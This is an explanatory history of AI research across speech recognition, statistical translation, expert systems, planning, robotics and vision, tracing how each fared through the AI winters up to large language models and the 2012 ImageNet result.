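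Even in the blocks world, many words needed special programming. "Picking up" one block meant lifting it, but "picking up" all the toys meant putting them away in the box. A box "contains" the things inside it, while a stack "contains" the blocks that form it. The definition of each word had to check for such cases, so a larger vocabulary would have required many more checks.

Winograd later said that SHRDLU's famous conversation was carefully scripted and that the program never worked reliably, even in its own small world. Haigh reports this in Communications of the ACM, adding that Winograd left AI to study software design and how people use computers.

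There is no sign that a loss of funding stopped the work first. ARPA's support for MIT's laboratory remained steady in the early 1970s, and the laboratory's *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* included plans to give SHRDLU more powerful problem-solving and to work on understanding stories.

From 1983, Doug Lenat tested whether researchers simply needed more time to write down the missing knowledge. His project, Cyc, set out to encode everyday knowledge for a program to reason with. Lenat estimated that encoding an encyclopedia's worth would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the program could learn the rest by reading. An industrial consortium paid for Cyc until 1994, throughout the second winter, and a private company then took it over. The collection has grown to 30 million rules, but Haigh writes that the grand vision did not materialise, partly because a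 single consistent knowledge base proved impossible.

Cyc had decades of support, so it is good evidence that the approach itself failed to extend to ordinary language. SHRDLU's limits would probably have held back this kind of research even without an AI winter.

### ARPA's speech programme

Speech research had a more measurable goal. Lawrence Roberts, who ran ARPA's computing office, wanted a system that could recognise 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a restricted subject, a quiet room and a limited number of speakers. In 1971 Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended a second five-year project to follow, according to the National Research Council.

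The most successful system was Harpy, built at Carnegie Mellon University. The table compares Harpy with the programme's targets, using figures from Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

| Measure | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected, from many speakers | Connected, from men and women |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Task | A restricted subject | Retrieving documents |
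| Sentences misunderstood | Under 10% | 5% |
| Computing per second of speech | About 300 million instructions | About a tenth of the target |

Harpy's developers built a large network in advance, in which each path represented one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Harpy compared incoming sound with stored examples of speech sounds and followed many paths at once, keeping only the best path and its close rivals at each step. This prevented the number of possibilities from exploding, the problem Lighthill had emphasised.

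Harpy also could not recognise a sentence that its developers had left out of the network. Reddy, one of its developers, acknowledged that the design needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to more than 10,000 words and a more complex grammar, though he did not consider this an insurmountable problem. In Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, replacing Harpy's simple grammar with a more complex one raised the share of misunderstood sentences from 16% to 26%.

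Vocabulary size is therefore a poor guide to the difficulty of a task. If a grammar allows only ten words at a certain point, the system has to choose among ten, whether it knows 1,000 words or 10,000. IBM's researchers introduced a better measure called perplexity, as Jelinek (2009) explains in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the system must choose from at each point.

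DARPA (formerly ARPA) ended the programme in 1976 without funding the second project. The organisers had not settled all the details of the tests at the start, and some researchers and DARPA managers concluded that the programme had missed its goals. J. C. R. Licklider, one of Roberts's advisers, thought it had met its main objectives but failed to produce "a conspicuously good demonstrable device". Reddy counted it among the few five-year predictions in AI that came true on time and within budget.

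Both views are reasonable. Harpy met a numerical target on a narrow task, but a sponsor could still doubt that the method would lead to a useful machine. The immediate cause of the programme's end was DARPA's decision to withdraw, which rested partly on a disputed judgement of the results.

Speech research continued after the cut because companies hired some of the researchers. James and Janet Baker had built a system called Dragon at Carnegie Mellon as part of the programme. They joined IBM in the mid-1970s, left in 1979 for an Exxon subsidiary, and founded their own company, Dragon Systems, in 1982, after Exxon gave up on speech recognition. DARPA, which had been the field's largest public sponsor, resumed large-scale funding in 1984 after a gap of about eight years, and gave Dragon Systems a contract in 1986.

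### How IBM chose between transcriptions

The Bakers' system, Dragon, was also the link to a different method, because it used a general probabilistic model while most other groups in the programme relied on stored templates and hand-written rules. Dragon got 51% of whole sentences wrong on average, compared with 69% for Carnegie Mellon's earlier Hearsay-I, but it ran 5 to 10 times more slowly.

IBM had started similar research in 1972. Jelinek, who led the group, recalls that the company feared computers would become fast enough for every customer, and hoped that speech recognition would need a great deal of computing power. Jelinek had trained in information theory, which includes how to recover messages from noisy signals, and the group treated speech recognition as a problem of this kind. The speaker chooses a string of words, W, and the computer receives a sound, A. The computer must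 find the most probable W given A.

By the rules of probability:

P(W given A) = P(A given W) × P(W) ÷ P(A)

P(A) is the same for every possible transcription, so the computer can ignore it and choose the W with the largest value of:

P(A given W) × P(W)

The first term is the probability that someone saying these words would produce this sound. The second is the probability that someone would say these words at all. IBM estimated the first with a part of the program it called the acoustic model, and the second with a part it called the language model.

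In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues give the example of a listener who cannot distinguish "till" from "tell" before the name "Bob". The numbers below are invented to show how IBM's method would choose between the two words.

| Quantity | "till Bob" | "tell Bob" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the sound, given the words | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the first word | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
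| Probability of "Bob" after that word | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Probability of the two words together | 0.000001 | 0.00002 |
| Sound × words | 0.0000005 | 0.000008 |

The sound fits "till Bob" slightly better, but people say "tell Bob" far more often. The final score for "tell Bob" is 16 times as high, so the program chooses it without any information about who Bob is or what telling means.

Hearsay-II applied specialist knowledge to the same problem. Separate programs for sounds, syllables, words and grammar recorded their guesses in a shared database called the blackboard, where other programs could extend them or change their ratings. Researchers had to write each program from what they knew about speech or language, whereas IBM's group could estimate its word probabilities by counting words in existing texts.

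Counting word sequences also required more text than IBM had. IBM predicted each word from the two before it, using counts of three-word sequences called trigrams. In the late 1970s the group chose a vocabulary of 5,000 words, which allows 5,000³, or 125 billion, trigrams. Its largest source of text was about 100 million words of legal documents, which IBM had made machine-readable while defending itself in an antitrust case, as Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM. Even if no trigram were repeated, this collection would contain less than 0.1% of the possible ones.

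A trigram missing from the text would have a probability of zero, so the program could never choose it, however clearly someone said it. IBM solved this by mixing three estimates. With illustrative weights, the formula is:

P(word) = 0.6 × frequency after the same two words + 0.3 × frequency after the same last word + 0.1 × frequency in the whole text

Suppose a word never follows a certain pair of words in the text, but follows the second word of the pair 1% of the time and makes up 0.1% of all words. Its estimated probability after that pair is 0 + 0.003 + 0.0001 = 0.0031, which is low but no longer zero.

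IBM's researchers expected a grammatical model to work better than trigrams. A linguist in the group promised to "just make a little grammar" but never did. The researchers also hoped that information about parts of speech would improve the predictions, but it did not.

By 1984 IBM's system, Tangora, could transcribe sentences from the company's own correspondence. Jelinek says it worked in almost real time, while Haigh writes that a mainframe needed a whole night for each sentence. Jelinek managed the project but was recalling it 25 years later. Both Tangora and Harpy worked best with samples of the speaker's own voice. Tangora's task was easier than Harpy's in one way, because its users had to pause between words. But Tangora had a vocabulary five times as large and worked on sentences that people had written for actual use, so its method had a clearer route to everyday use.

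### Translation during the second winter

In 1987, the first year of the second winter on the usual dates, Jelinek's group applied the same method to translation. To translate a French sentence, F, the program looked for the English sentence, E, with the largest value of:

P(F given E) × P(E)

The group estimated the first term from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. None of its members spoke French at first, so several took a two-week course.

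Other language researchers were not yet convinced. An anonymous reviewer rejected the group's first results for a 1988 conference, writing, "The crude force of computers is not science." The reviewer also claimed that researchers had recognised the statistical approach to translation as a mistake by 1950. The field's main journal published the work in 1990, and Jelinek gave a keynote at the association's annual conference that year. By about 1992 statistical parsing was also mainstream, which fits the shift of topics in the ACL Anthology.

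Government money supported this change in the middle of the AI winter. In 1987 Jelinek visited Jack Schwartz, the DARPA official who was about to make deep cuts to AI funding, and asked for a large shared collection of American texts. Jelinek recalls that Schwartz immediately told a colleague to organise it. The result was the Linguistic Data Consortium, which still supplies data to language researchers. IBM also paid the University of Lancaster for a collection of parsed sentences. IBM wanted quantity more than perfect accuracy, so local people without expert training in linguistics did the work.

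DARPA had also learned from the dispute over Harpy. When it returned to speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests in advance, and systems then competed in annual evaluations. Groups from AT&T, Cambridge University and France joined, and every participant quickly adopted the most successful techniques. According to the National Research Council, critics thought this narrowed the range of methods and reflected a retreat from basic research. A promising approach that took years to show results would have struggled in such a system.

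IBM's speech group lost leading members just as its methods were spreading. Robert Mercer and Peter Brown left in 1993 for the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, where at least ten former members of the group eventually worked. When researchers leave a field, therefore, their approach has not necessarily failed.

The best explanation for the decline of hand-written methods in speech and language is that a rival method displaced them. The hand-written methods had hit technical limits, while the rival could use growing amounts of text and computing power. The second winter may have hastened the change by making sponsors more eager for measurable results, but the rival method was already 15 years old when that winter began.

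### From trigrams to large language models

Neural networks later replaced statistical methods, and language research as a whole again did not decline. In an address reprinted as Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017), Christopher Manning of Stanford said deep learning hit the main language conferences with full force in 2015. A colleague had just compared the field to a rabbit in the headlights, "waiting to be flattened".

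Neural networks had already greatly improved speech recognition. Google, for example, reported that a new network had cut errors in its voicemail transcripts by 49%. Gains in tasks that depend more on meaning were smaller, and Manning thought they might stay that way. Most of the early benefit came from representing each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for words of similar meaning.

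Representing each word as a list of numbers reduces the problem IBM had with rare trigrams. If "tell Bob" is common in the training text and "tell Alice" never appears, a trigram model has no direct evidence about the second phrase. A neural network can use what it has learned about "Bob" because the two names have similar lists. The lists also make it practical to predict a word from a passage much longer than the two words before it.

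Large language models do the same basic job as IBM's language model, from which they get part of their name. They estimate which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next, using a neural network instead of a table of counts. Manning's doubts about the size of the gains proved wrong, since a single model can now translate, summarise and answer questions.

The 2026 counts by Muntakim and colleagues and by Senator show that research has followed quickly. Neither gives the share of all language research that now uses these models.

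Manning had also argued that language researchers need not worry, because the problems of language would remain whatever methods people used. Translation has remained a research problem even after other methods replaced both hand-written rules and IBM's count-based approach.

### How an expert system works

An expert system has two main parts: a set of rules taken from specialists, and an inference engine that applies them. Consider two invented rules for checking a customer's order for a computer:

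1. If the order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If the order includes a controller but no free slot for it, add a second cabinet.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a cabinet that is already full. The inference engine compares the order with both rules. Only the first rule applies, so the engine adds a controller. The second rule then applies because of the new controller, so the engine adds a cabinet. Neither rule applies any more, so the engine stops.

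The engine does not depend on the subject of the rules. Stanford researchers removed the medical rules from Mycin and kept its engine as Emycin, a "shell" that others could fill with their own rules. Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, wrote rules and ran them on test cases. When the system made a mistake, they traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the expert what to change.

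The same example shows why such systems were brittle. If the manufacturer starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller, the first rule will add a part that nobody needs, and the second may then add an unnecessary cabinet. Someone has to notice the mistake, find the rules responsible and check that correcting them does not cause errors elsewhere.

### XCON and its imitators

XCON, the most famous commercial expert system, did a job like the one in the example. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed it for the computer manufacturer DEC, to turn customers' requirements into complete plans for VAX computers. The first version had 480 rules. According to accounts that Haigh summarises in Communications of the ACM, XCON shortened delivery times by months because it removed a long process of review and testing. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

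By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff to maintain the rules and infrastructure of its internal expert systems. Its claimed savings came to almost $700,000 per staff member, which easily justified the expense if the figures were right. A smaller company saving $1 million a year might still need several specialists whenever its products changed, and their salaries could soon use up most of the savings.

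Most buyers were closer to the second position. They had bought software meant to replace scarce experts, then found they needed new experts to maintain it. A shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages, and few companies could develop the skills in-house. Meanwhile, Peter Hart, who founded a start-up in 1983, remembered about one new company appearing each week.

A change of fashion among investors cannot fully explain the collapse of expert systems. Haigh compares them with relational databases, which store information in linked tables. Both began as disputed ideas, led to impressive prototypes, and reached the market through start-ups with close university ties. Database companies such as Oracle thrived because their products became basic infrastructure for business, while most customers struggled to use expert systems well.

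Critics had identified the technical problems with expert systems before the market fell and the field lost funding. In 1985, when investors were still putting money in, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, described expert systems as the first real commercial products of AI research. But it found serious weaknesses that would need "fundamental breakthroughs" to overcome.

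### The market for Lisp machines

Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations with special processors for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. Researchers from MIT founded two companies to sell them. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative helped create demand for them by attracting industry and private investors to AI.

General-purpose workstations, especially those from Sun Microsystems, improved quickly and soon undermined the market for Lisp machines. Software companies also produced expert-system shells for cheaper computers. Customers who still wanted expert systems had less and less reason to buy special hardware, and the Lisp machine industry collapsed, as the National Research Council recounts. These cheaper alternatives would have threatened the manufacturers even if expert systems had worked perfectly.

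Expert systems worked for narrow, stable tasks, but they declined partly because they were too expensive to maintain for many others, and disappointed buyers stopped paying for them. The loss of these buyers then became part of the wider AI winter, as investors and managers lost interest in anything sold as AI. Some users also began to say "knowledge-based systems" instead, because the word "expert" raised expectations too high.

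Expert systems remained in use after the boom. A 1997 review estimated that more than 12,000 stand-alone systems were in operation and that the North American market was worth about $250 million a year, or about 70% of all commercial AI. Companies were also building small expert systems into other software, most of which they kept private, where market surveys and counts of AI papers were likely to miss them.

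## Case histories: planning, robotics and vision

Of these three subfields, only robotics suffered a deep cut in funding. Planning kept its sponsors through the second winter, and its share of AI research is small mainly because other subfields grew faster. Vision researchers changed their methods twice, but the subfield kept growing.

### How STRIPS finds a plan

Most planning research descends from STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Nilsson and Fikes described the program in *STRIPS* (1970) while they were still building it for the institute's robot, with money from ARPA and NASA. STRIPS stores the state of the world as a list of facts. Each action, or operator, has preconditions that must be true before the robot can take it, a delete list of facts the action makes false, and an add list of facts it makes true.

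Suppose a robot is in the kitchen, a box is in the hall, and the goal is to have the box in the study. Two operators are enough:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go from kitchen to hall | Robot in kitchen | Robot in kitchen | Robot in hall |
| Push box from hall to study | Robot in hall, box in hall | Robot in hall, box in hall | Robot in study, box in study |

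STRIPS compares the goal with the current facts. The box is not in the study, so the program looks for an operator that would put it there and finds "push". The robot must be in the hall to push the box, so getting to the hall becomes a new goal, which "go" achieves. The plan is to go to the hall and then push the box to the study.

The delete and add lists avoid a problem in Cordell Green's earlier program, which treated planning as one long logical proof. Green's program needed an extra rule for everything an action left unchanged, such as a rule that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. In STRIPS, a fact remains true unless an action deletes it.

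### Why planning is hard

The number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of objects. With ten rooms and ten boxes, the robot and each box can be in any of the ten rooms, which gives 10¹¹, or 100 billion, states. An eleventh box multiplies the total by ten. Nilsson and Fikes expected trying every possible action to be impractical, so they made STRIPS consider only actions that reduce the difference between the current state and the goal.

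In some problems even the shortest plan is exponentially long. For example, a row of switches might start all off, with the goal of turning them all on. You can turn on a switch only when every switch to its right is on, and doing so turns those switches off. With three switches, the states after each step are 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111, so the plan takes seven steps. With n switches it takes 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is more than a billion for 30 switches.

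Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that planning is, in general, PSPACE-complete. This means that, in the worst case, it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows only as a power of the problem's size. No known method solves PSPACE-complete problems in time that also grows only as a power of the problem's size.

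Planning needs little memory because a program can check whether a plan exists without storing the plan. To find out whether eight steps can lead from state A to state B, the program tries every possible halfway state and checks whether four steps are enough for each half. It checks each half the same way, by splitting it again. Even a plan of a billion steps requires only about 30 halvings, so the program stores only about 30 states at a time. But trying so many halfway states takes an enormous amount of time.

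Bylander then looked for restrictions that make planning easier. The table gives the main results. NP-complete problems are probably easier than PSPACE-complete ones, but nobody knows a fast method for them either.

| Restriction on every operator | Finding whether a plan exists | Finding whether a plan of a given length exists |
|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| At most two preconditions and two effects | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
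| Effects only make facts true | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Preconditions only require facts to be true; one effect | Fast | NP-complete |
| One precondition; fixed number of goals | Fast | Fast |
| No preconditions | Fast | NP-complete |

Stacking blocks, with small changes to the usual rules, belongs in the fourth row. A program can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. This produces a plan quickly, but usually not the shortest one.

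Bylander judged the results "not encouraging for domain-independent planning", in which one program plans for any kind of problem. Planning did not fade after 1994, so theoretical difficulty alone is not enough to end a subfield. The results describe the worst cases, and most practical problems are easier. Researchers are still extending the theory, for example in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026).

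### Military planning during the second winter

Planning research had reliable military funding in the 1990s. In *Smart Planning* (1996), the Edinburgh planning researcher Austin Tate puts the budget of a joint DARPA and US Air Force programme at about $66 million for 1989 to 1998, or about $7 million a year. That period covers most of the second winter, as usually dated, and nearly all of the embryo stage. In 1996 DARPA also started an $80 million project on military supply, according to *The DARPA advanced logistics project*.

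The joint programme's best-known product was DART, the transport planner that US forces used during the Gulf War. *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* (Berliner, Thacker and McCormack, 1992) explains that most of the first version came from an intensive effort in the autumn of 1990. Two US military commands used it that winter. Staff had often waited days after simulating a transport plan before they could change it, and DART reduced the wait to minutes.

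Tate cites a 1994 US Commerce Department report that found DART had repaid all government spending on AI over 30 years. But Berliner and colleagues describe its main benefits as modern workstations, a relational database, a graphical interface and fast transport models. Human planners used these to find errors and compare alternatives. DART is therefore weak evidence that programs like STRIPS could plan a military operation on their own.

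Other scheduling work for the same war took place outside AI. The Military Airlift Command flew more than 100 missions a day to the Persian Gulf, and each needed an aircraft, a crew and support at seven or more airfields. The command developed a scheduling system called ADANS with Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* describes this work and appeared in a journal of operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources. A count of AI papers would probably miss it, although assigning aircraft to missions is a typical scheduling problem.

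### New planners in the 1990s

While the military was funding applications, researchers found better ways to search for plans. Graphplan, which appeared in 1995, first works out which facts could be true after one step, two steps and so on, and which of them cannot be true together. In the example of the box, the robot could be in the hall after one step, but the box could not be in the study until after two. Graphplan therefore doesn't search for a one-step plan.

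Another method turns planning into a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false values can meet a set of logical conditions. One variable might stand for "the robot is in the hall after step 1" and another for "the robot pushes the box in step 2". A condition allows the second to be true only if the first is. If no choice of values works for a one-step plan, the program tries two steps. These planners can use any general satisfiability solver, so they improve whenever the solvers do.

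BlackBox, by Henry Kautz and Bart Selman, combined the two methods. It was one of the leading planners of the 1990s, and they developed it in the middle of the second AI winter, as Kautz dates it.

A third method estimates how far each state is from the goal and explores the most promising states first. The Fast Forward planner of 2000 made its estimate by ignoring delete lists, the facts that each action makes false. In this simplified version of the problem, a robot that goes from the kitchen to the hall is in both rooms at once. Facts only accumulate, so a rough plan is easy to find, and its length serves as the estimate. The planner thus guides its search of the hard problem by solving one of the easy cases in Bylander's analysis, in which preconditions only require facts to be true and effects only make facts true.

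### What the planning competitions show

The International Planning Competition has compared planners on the same problems since 1998. Researchers made this possible by agreeing on PDDL, a common language for describing planning problems. PDDL's lead author, Drew McDermott, had warned in 1984 of an AI winter.

Results from different years are hard to compare because the problems and computers changed. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) therefore ran 29 planners from the competitions of 1998 to 2023 on the same modern computers. Each planner had 30 minutes and four gigabytes of memory per problem. For each competition, the table shows the most problems solved by any single planner available by then.

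| Competition | Best planner so far | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox | 42 |
| 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2006 | Fast Forward | 537 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 |
| 2011 | New version of LAMA | 781 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 |

The best planner of 2023 solved almost 23 times as many problems as the best planner of 1998 on the same computers, so the improvement comes from better methods. Each competition since 2008 produced a new leader.

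Progress also plateaued between 2000 and 2008, when no planner in the collection beat Fast Forward. The test may explain part of this plateau, because some early competitions rewarded other qualities, such as handling a richer language. Lequen and colleagues also could not obtain the code of some planners from before 2008. They began the study partly because LAMA's results in the 2023 competition were another sign of stagnation. LAMA, first released in 2008, still came fourth of 22 planners in one part of that competition and outperformed every entrant in another.

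### Planning on a spacecraft

In May 1999, when attendance at AI conferences was near its low point, NASA's AI planner, Remote Agent, took control of Deep Space 1, a space probe for testing new technologies. Engineers gave Remote Agent goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation or firing the engine, instead of the usual detailed sequence of timed commands.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) describes Remote Agent's three main parts. A planner and scheduler worked out what to do and when, an executive carried out the plan, and a diagnosis program compared the spacecraft's behaviour with a model of how it should behave. All three had to share 32 megabytes of memory and less than half the time of a 20-megahertz processor.

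The team simulated four failures. In the first, the camera appeared to be stuck on, so the plan to switch it off failed. Remote Agent made a new plan that allowed for the power the camera was using. In the other three, it restarted an electronics unit, traced a fault to a sensor rather than the device it measured, and compensated for a stuck thruster.

The experiment also had a real failure within 24 hours, when a timing error between two parts of the program kept the software from turning off the engine. The error had never appeared in about 3,000 runs on Earth, according to *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from JPL, the laboratory that managed the mission. After a pause, Remote Agent ran for another six hours and met its remaining objectives. Controllers had allowed a total of 35 hours, so the test showed that on-board planning was possible, but not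 that it was reliable enough for a whole mission.

### Why planning has a small share

Stagnation explains little of planning's small share of AI research. Planners' progress plateaued from 2000 to 2008, which may be connected with the dip in highly cited planning preprints. But planners have improved since, and the subfield still has its own competitions and conference. The 2026 meeting of ICAPS, the main planning conference, received 397 submissions and accepted 90, or 23%, according to ICAPS's *Preface* (2026). The papers' subjects ranged from routes for groups of robots to semiconductor manufacturing. That year, the International Planning Competition (2026) had contests for problems with numerical quantities, such as fuel.

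Some planning work has moved to operations research and constraint solving, as the Gulf airlift shows. The exchange went both ways. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that AI journals published more and more work on constraint satisfaction in the early 2000s, and that this work produced techniques with wide industrial uses. Constraint satisfaction means choosing values that obey a set of restrictions, such as start times for jobs that need the same machine. None of these sources gives the number of researchers or papers that moved, so the size of the loss is unknown.

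Faster growth in other subfields is the best-supported explanation for planning's decline. The growth in planning patents suggests that demand for planning remained strong, and the field's conference is still active. But that conference has only 90 papers, while the main vision conference now publishes thousands.

### Language models as planners

Early large language models were very poor planners, but recent ones match the best specialised programs on some tests. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight kinds from the 2023 competition and checked every plan with separate software. The models could not use any tools. In a later version of the study, which includes a model from 2026, they obtained these results:

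| System | Problems solved | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

To test whether the models depend on familiar words, Corrêa and colleagues replaced names such as "truck" and "drive" with random strings, which makes no difference to an ordinary planner. The last column shows the results. Every language model that had solved any problems before now solved fewer, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer.

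Gemini often recognised four of the eight kinds of problem from their structure alone and never recognised the other four. Its training may have helped it with the first four, but it lost seven problems in each group, so remembering familiar puzzles cannot explain most of its success. For stacking blocks, it often used the simple method of putting everything on the table first.

The results varied greatly by type of problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, compared with 31 for the best planner. On problems about planetary rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Planners usually finish in seconds on one processor, while the models need many graphics chips. Planners also have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan, because they can guarantee that no shorter one exists.

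Other researchers use language models to write planning software instead of plans. In *GenePlan* (2026), models wrote and repeatedly improved programs for eight kinds of problem. The programs averaged 0.91 on a measure of plan quality where 1 is best, while the established planner Fast Downward averaged 0.93. *LeanPlan* (2026) uses models to write estimates of the distance to the goal and proofs that the estimates are never too high. A standard search method that uses such an estimate is guaranteed to find the shortest plan.

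Planning has also become part of research on AI agents that use other software. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), an agent must find and combine tools from a very large collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of the tasks, but most other models completed fewer than 60%. Papers like this could make planning grow as a research task even if fewer people work on planners descended from STRIPS.

### Shakey and the loss of robotics funding

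STRIPS was part of Shakey, the first general-purpose mobile robot, which SRI developed from the late 1960s. Shakey built a model of its surroundings from sensor data, used the model to plan a series of actions and then tried to carry them out. Its second computer had less than a megabyte of main memory for vision, planning and control.

ARPA's money for Shakey eventually "dried up", as Haigh puts it in Communications of the ACM. The cut was part of DARPA's shift towards research with a defined military purpose, but the robot also had too little computing power to keep an accurate model of an ordinary room. Shakey's methods long outlasted its funding. STRIPS became the basis of planning research, and Peter Hart's A* is still a standard way of finding routes.

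Robotics had a similar experience in the 1980s. At the end of 1987, DARPA abandoned its main autonomous land vehicle project, which had met some of its navigation goals but fallen short of the larger plan. DARPA had also funded Navlab, a series of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon that Haigh considers an important foundation for later ones.

Navlab continued research on self-driving vehicles through the second winter, despite the loss of the main project. In 1989 its researchers trained a small neural network to steer from camera images by having it copy a human driver. In 1995 another Navlab vehicle, which did not use a neural network, steered itself for about 98% of a journey across the United States while people controlled the speed.

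### Brooks's case against world models

Rodney Brooks, who became head of MIT's AI laboratory in 1997, thought Shakey's approach was wrong. An insect has a tiny brain and probably no detailed model of a room, yet it moves far more fluently than Shakey did. Brooks argued that robots should respond directly to their surroundings. One simple behaviour might steer the robot away from obstacles, another might make it follow walls, and a third might send it towards open space. Such a robot can react at once because it does not have to update a model and make a plan first.

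Brooks also disliked AI's division into subfields, which he called "a retreat into specialized subproblems" (quoted by Haigh in Communications of the ACM). He was partly complaining about the success of the subfields, which could make progress on vision or speech without building a complete intelligent machine.

The approach worked well for simple tasks. By the early 2000s, people were using millions of robotic vacuum cleaners from iRobot, the company that Brooks and his students founded. But a robot that only reacts cannot work out the best order for a series of deliveries. Even in vacuum cleaning, better and cheaper hardware eventually brought back models of the world, which Brooks had rejected. In 2015 iRobot introduced a cleaner that used a camera to map the home so that it could cover the floor systematically.

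### The driving challenges

DARPA returned to self-driving vehicles with three public competitions. In March 2004, 15 vehicles started a course of about 142 miles through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon, drove a little over seven miles. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a different, 132-mile desert course. Stanford's Stanley won in just under seven hours. In 2007 the vehicles had to drive among other traffic on the streets of a disused air base. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon's Boss won.

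Stanley combined several older ideas. Like Shakey, it kept a map of its surroundings and planned a path through it. But its map used probabilities to allow for sensor errors, and Stanley used machine learning to recognise the road. Lasers identified safe ground close to the vehicle, and the software then looked for ground of similar colour further away in the camera image. This let Stanley see far enough ahead to drive fast.

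By 2005 the teams had had an extra year to test their vehicles, and they knew what had gone wrong in 2004. No funding cut or sudden scientific breakthrough explains the difference between the two years. The results suggest that the failures of the 1980s came partly from weak sensors and slow computers, and that building a model of the world was not a mistake in itself.

### Robots trained on images and language

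Many recent robots use a single neural network to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early example. Its developers divided each possible change in the arm's position into 256 levels, so that a movement became a short series of numbers. They then trained a model on web data and records of robots at work. The model predicted the next movement the same way it predicted the next word of a text. In situations not covered in its training, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for the previous version.

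RT-2 could use knowledge from the web that nobody had demonstrated on a robot, for example to choose an object to use as a hammer. Shakey's developers would have had to write such knowledge down as rules. The old problems remain, though. Yuan, Huang and colleagues write in *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* (2025) that many robots still depend on rigid, task-specific software. Language models can also invent facts, and they have trouble turning abstract instructions into exact physical movements.

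Robotics is now much larger than it was before either winter, and thousands of people attend each of its two main conferences. The cuts of the 1970s and 1980s seriously damaged particular projects, but the subfield recovered, partly by using learning methods from vision and language.

### Vision by hand-written rules

Early vision programs tried to work out the shapes of objects from the lines in an image. In the early 1970s, several researchers studied drawings of solid objects with flat sides. Each line in such a drawing can show a ridge, a groove or an outer edge, and the object can be on either side of an outer edge, so there are four possible labels for a line.

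Two lines that meet in a corner can be labelled in 4 × 4 = 16 ways, but only six can occur if three surfaces meet at each corner of the object. Each line must also have the same label at both ends. A program could therefore compare neighbouring corners and rule out combinations, often until only one interpretation was left. This was one of the first uses of constraint satisfaction, which later became important in scheduling.

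The method worked on clean drawings of blocks. In photographs, which contain shadows, curved surfaces and textures, programs often missed lines or found ones that were not there. A single wrong line could make every interpretation seem impossible. Shakey's developers met this problem and switched from looking for separate line segments to dividing the image into regions and using information about the whole scene earlier. The approach failed because its rules, though sound for an ideal world, were too fragile for real images.

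### Statistical recognition and neural networks

From the 1990s, vision researchers relied more on learning from examples. People still decided what the program should measure in an image, such as the directions of edges in each small area. A statistical method then learned which measurements distinguished, say, a pedestrian from a tree. By the 2000s this approach could find faces quickly enough for digital cameras. People wrote less of the program by hand, but the results still depended on how well they chose the measurements.

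Neural networks were already successful at one narrow visual task. Bell Labs began using them to read handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, with training data from the US Postal Service, which wanted to automate ZIP code reading. Haigh notes in Communications of the ACM that by 1996 they were part of commercial cheque-reading machines. The developers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who later became leaders of deep learning. The project lasted through the second AI winter because a large company paid for it and had customers for the result.

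There are only ten digits, however, and they appear on a plain background. Most objects are much harder to recognise, and few vision researchers used neural networks until the 2010s because the field lacked the labelled images and computing power to train larger ones.

### The ImageNet result

ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs, supplied the images. In its yearly competition, programs trained on about 1.2 million of them and then sorted new photographs into 1,000 categories, including many breeds of dog. A program could give five answers for each photograph and made an error only if all five were wrong.

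In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network with eight layers of adjustable weights. It had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry from another group. The network therefore made about 42% fewer errors:

(26.2 − 15.3) ÷ 26.2 ≈ 0.42

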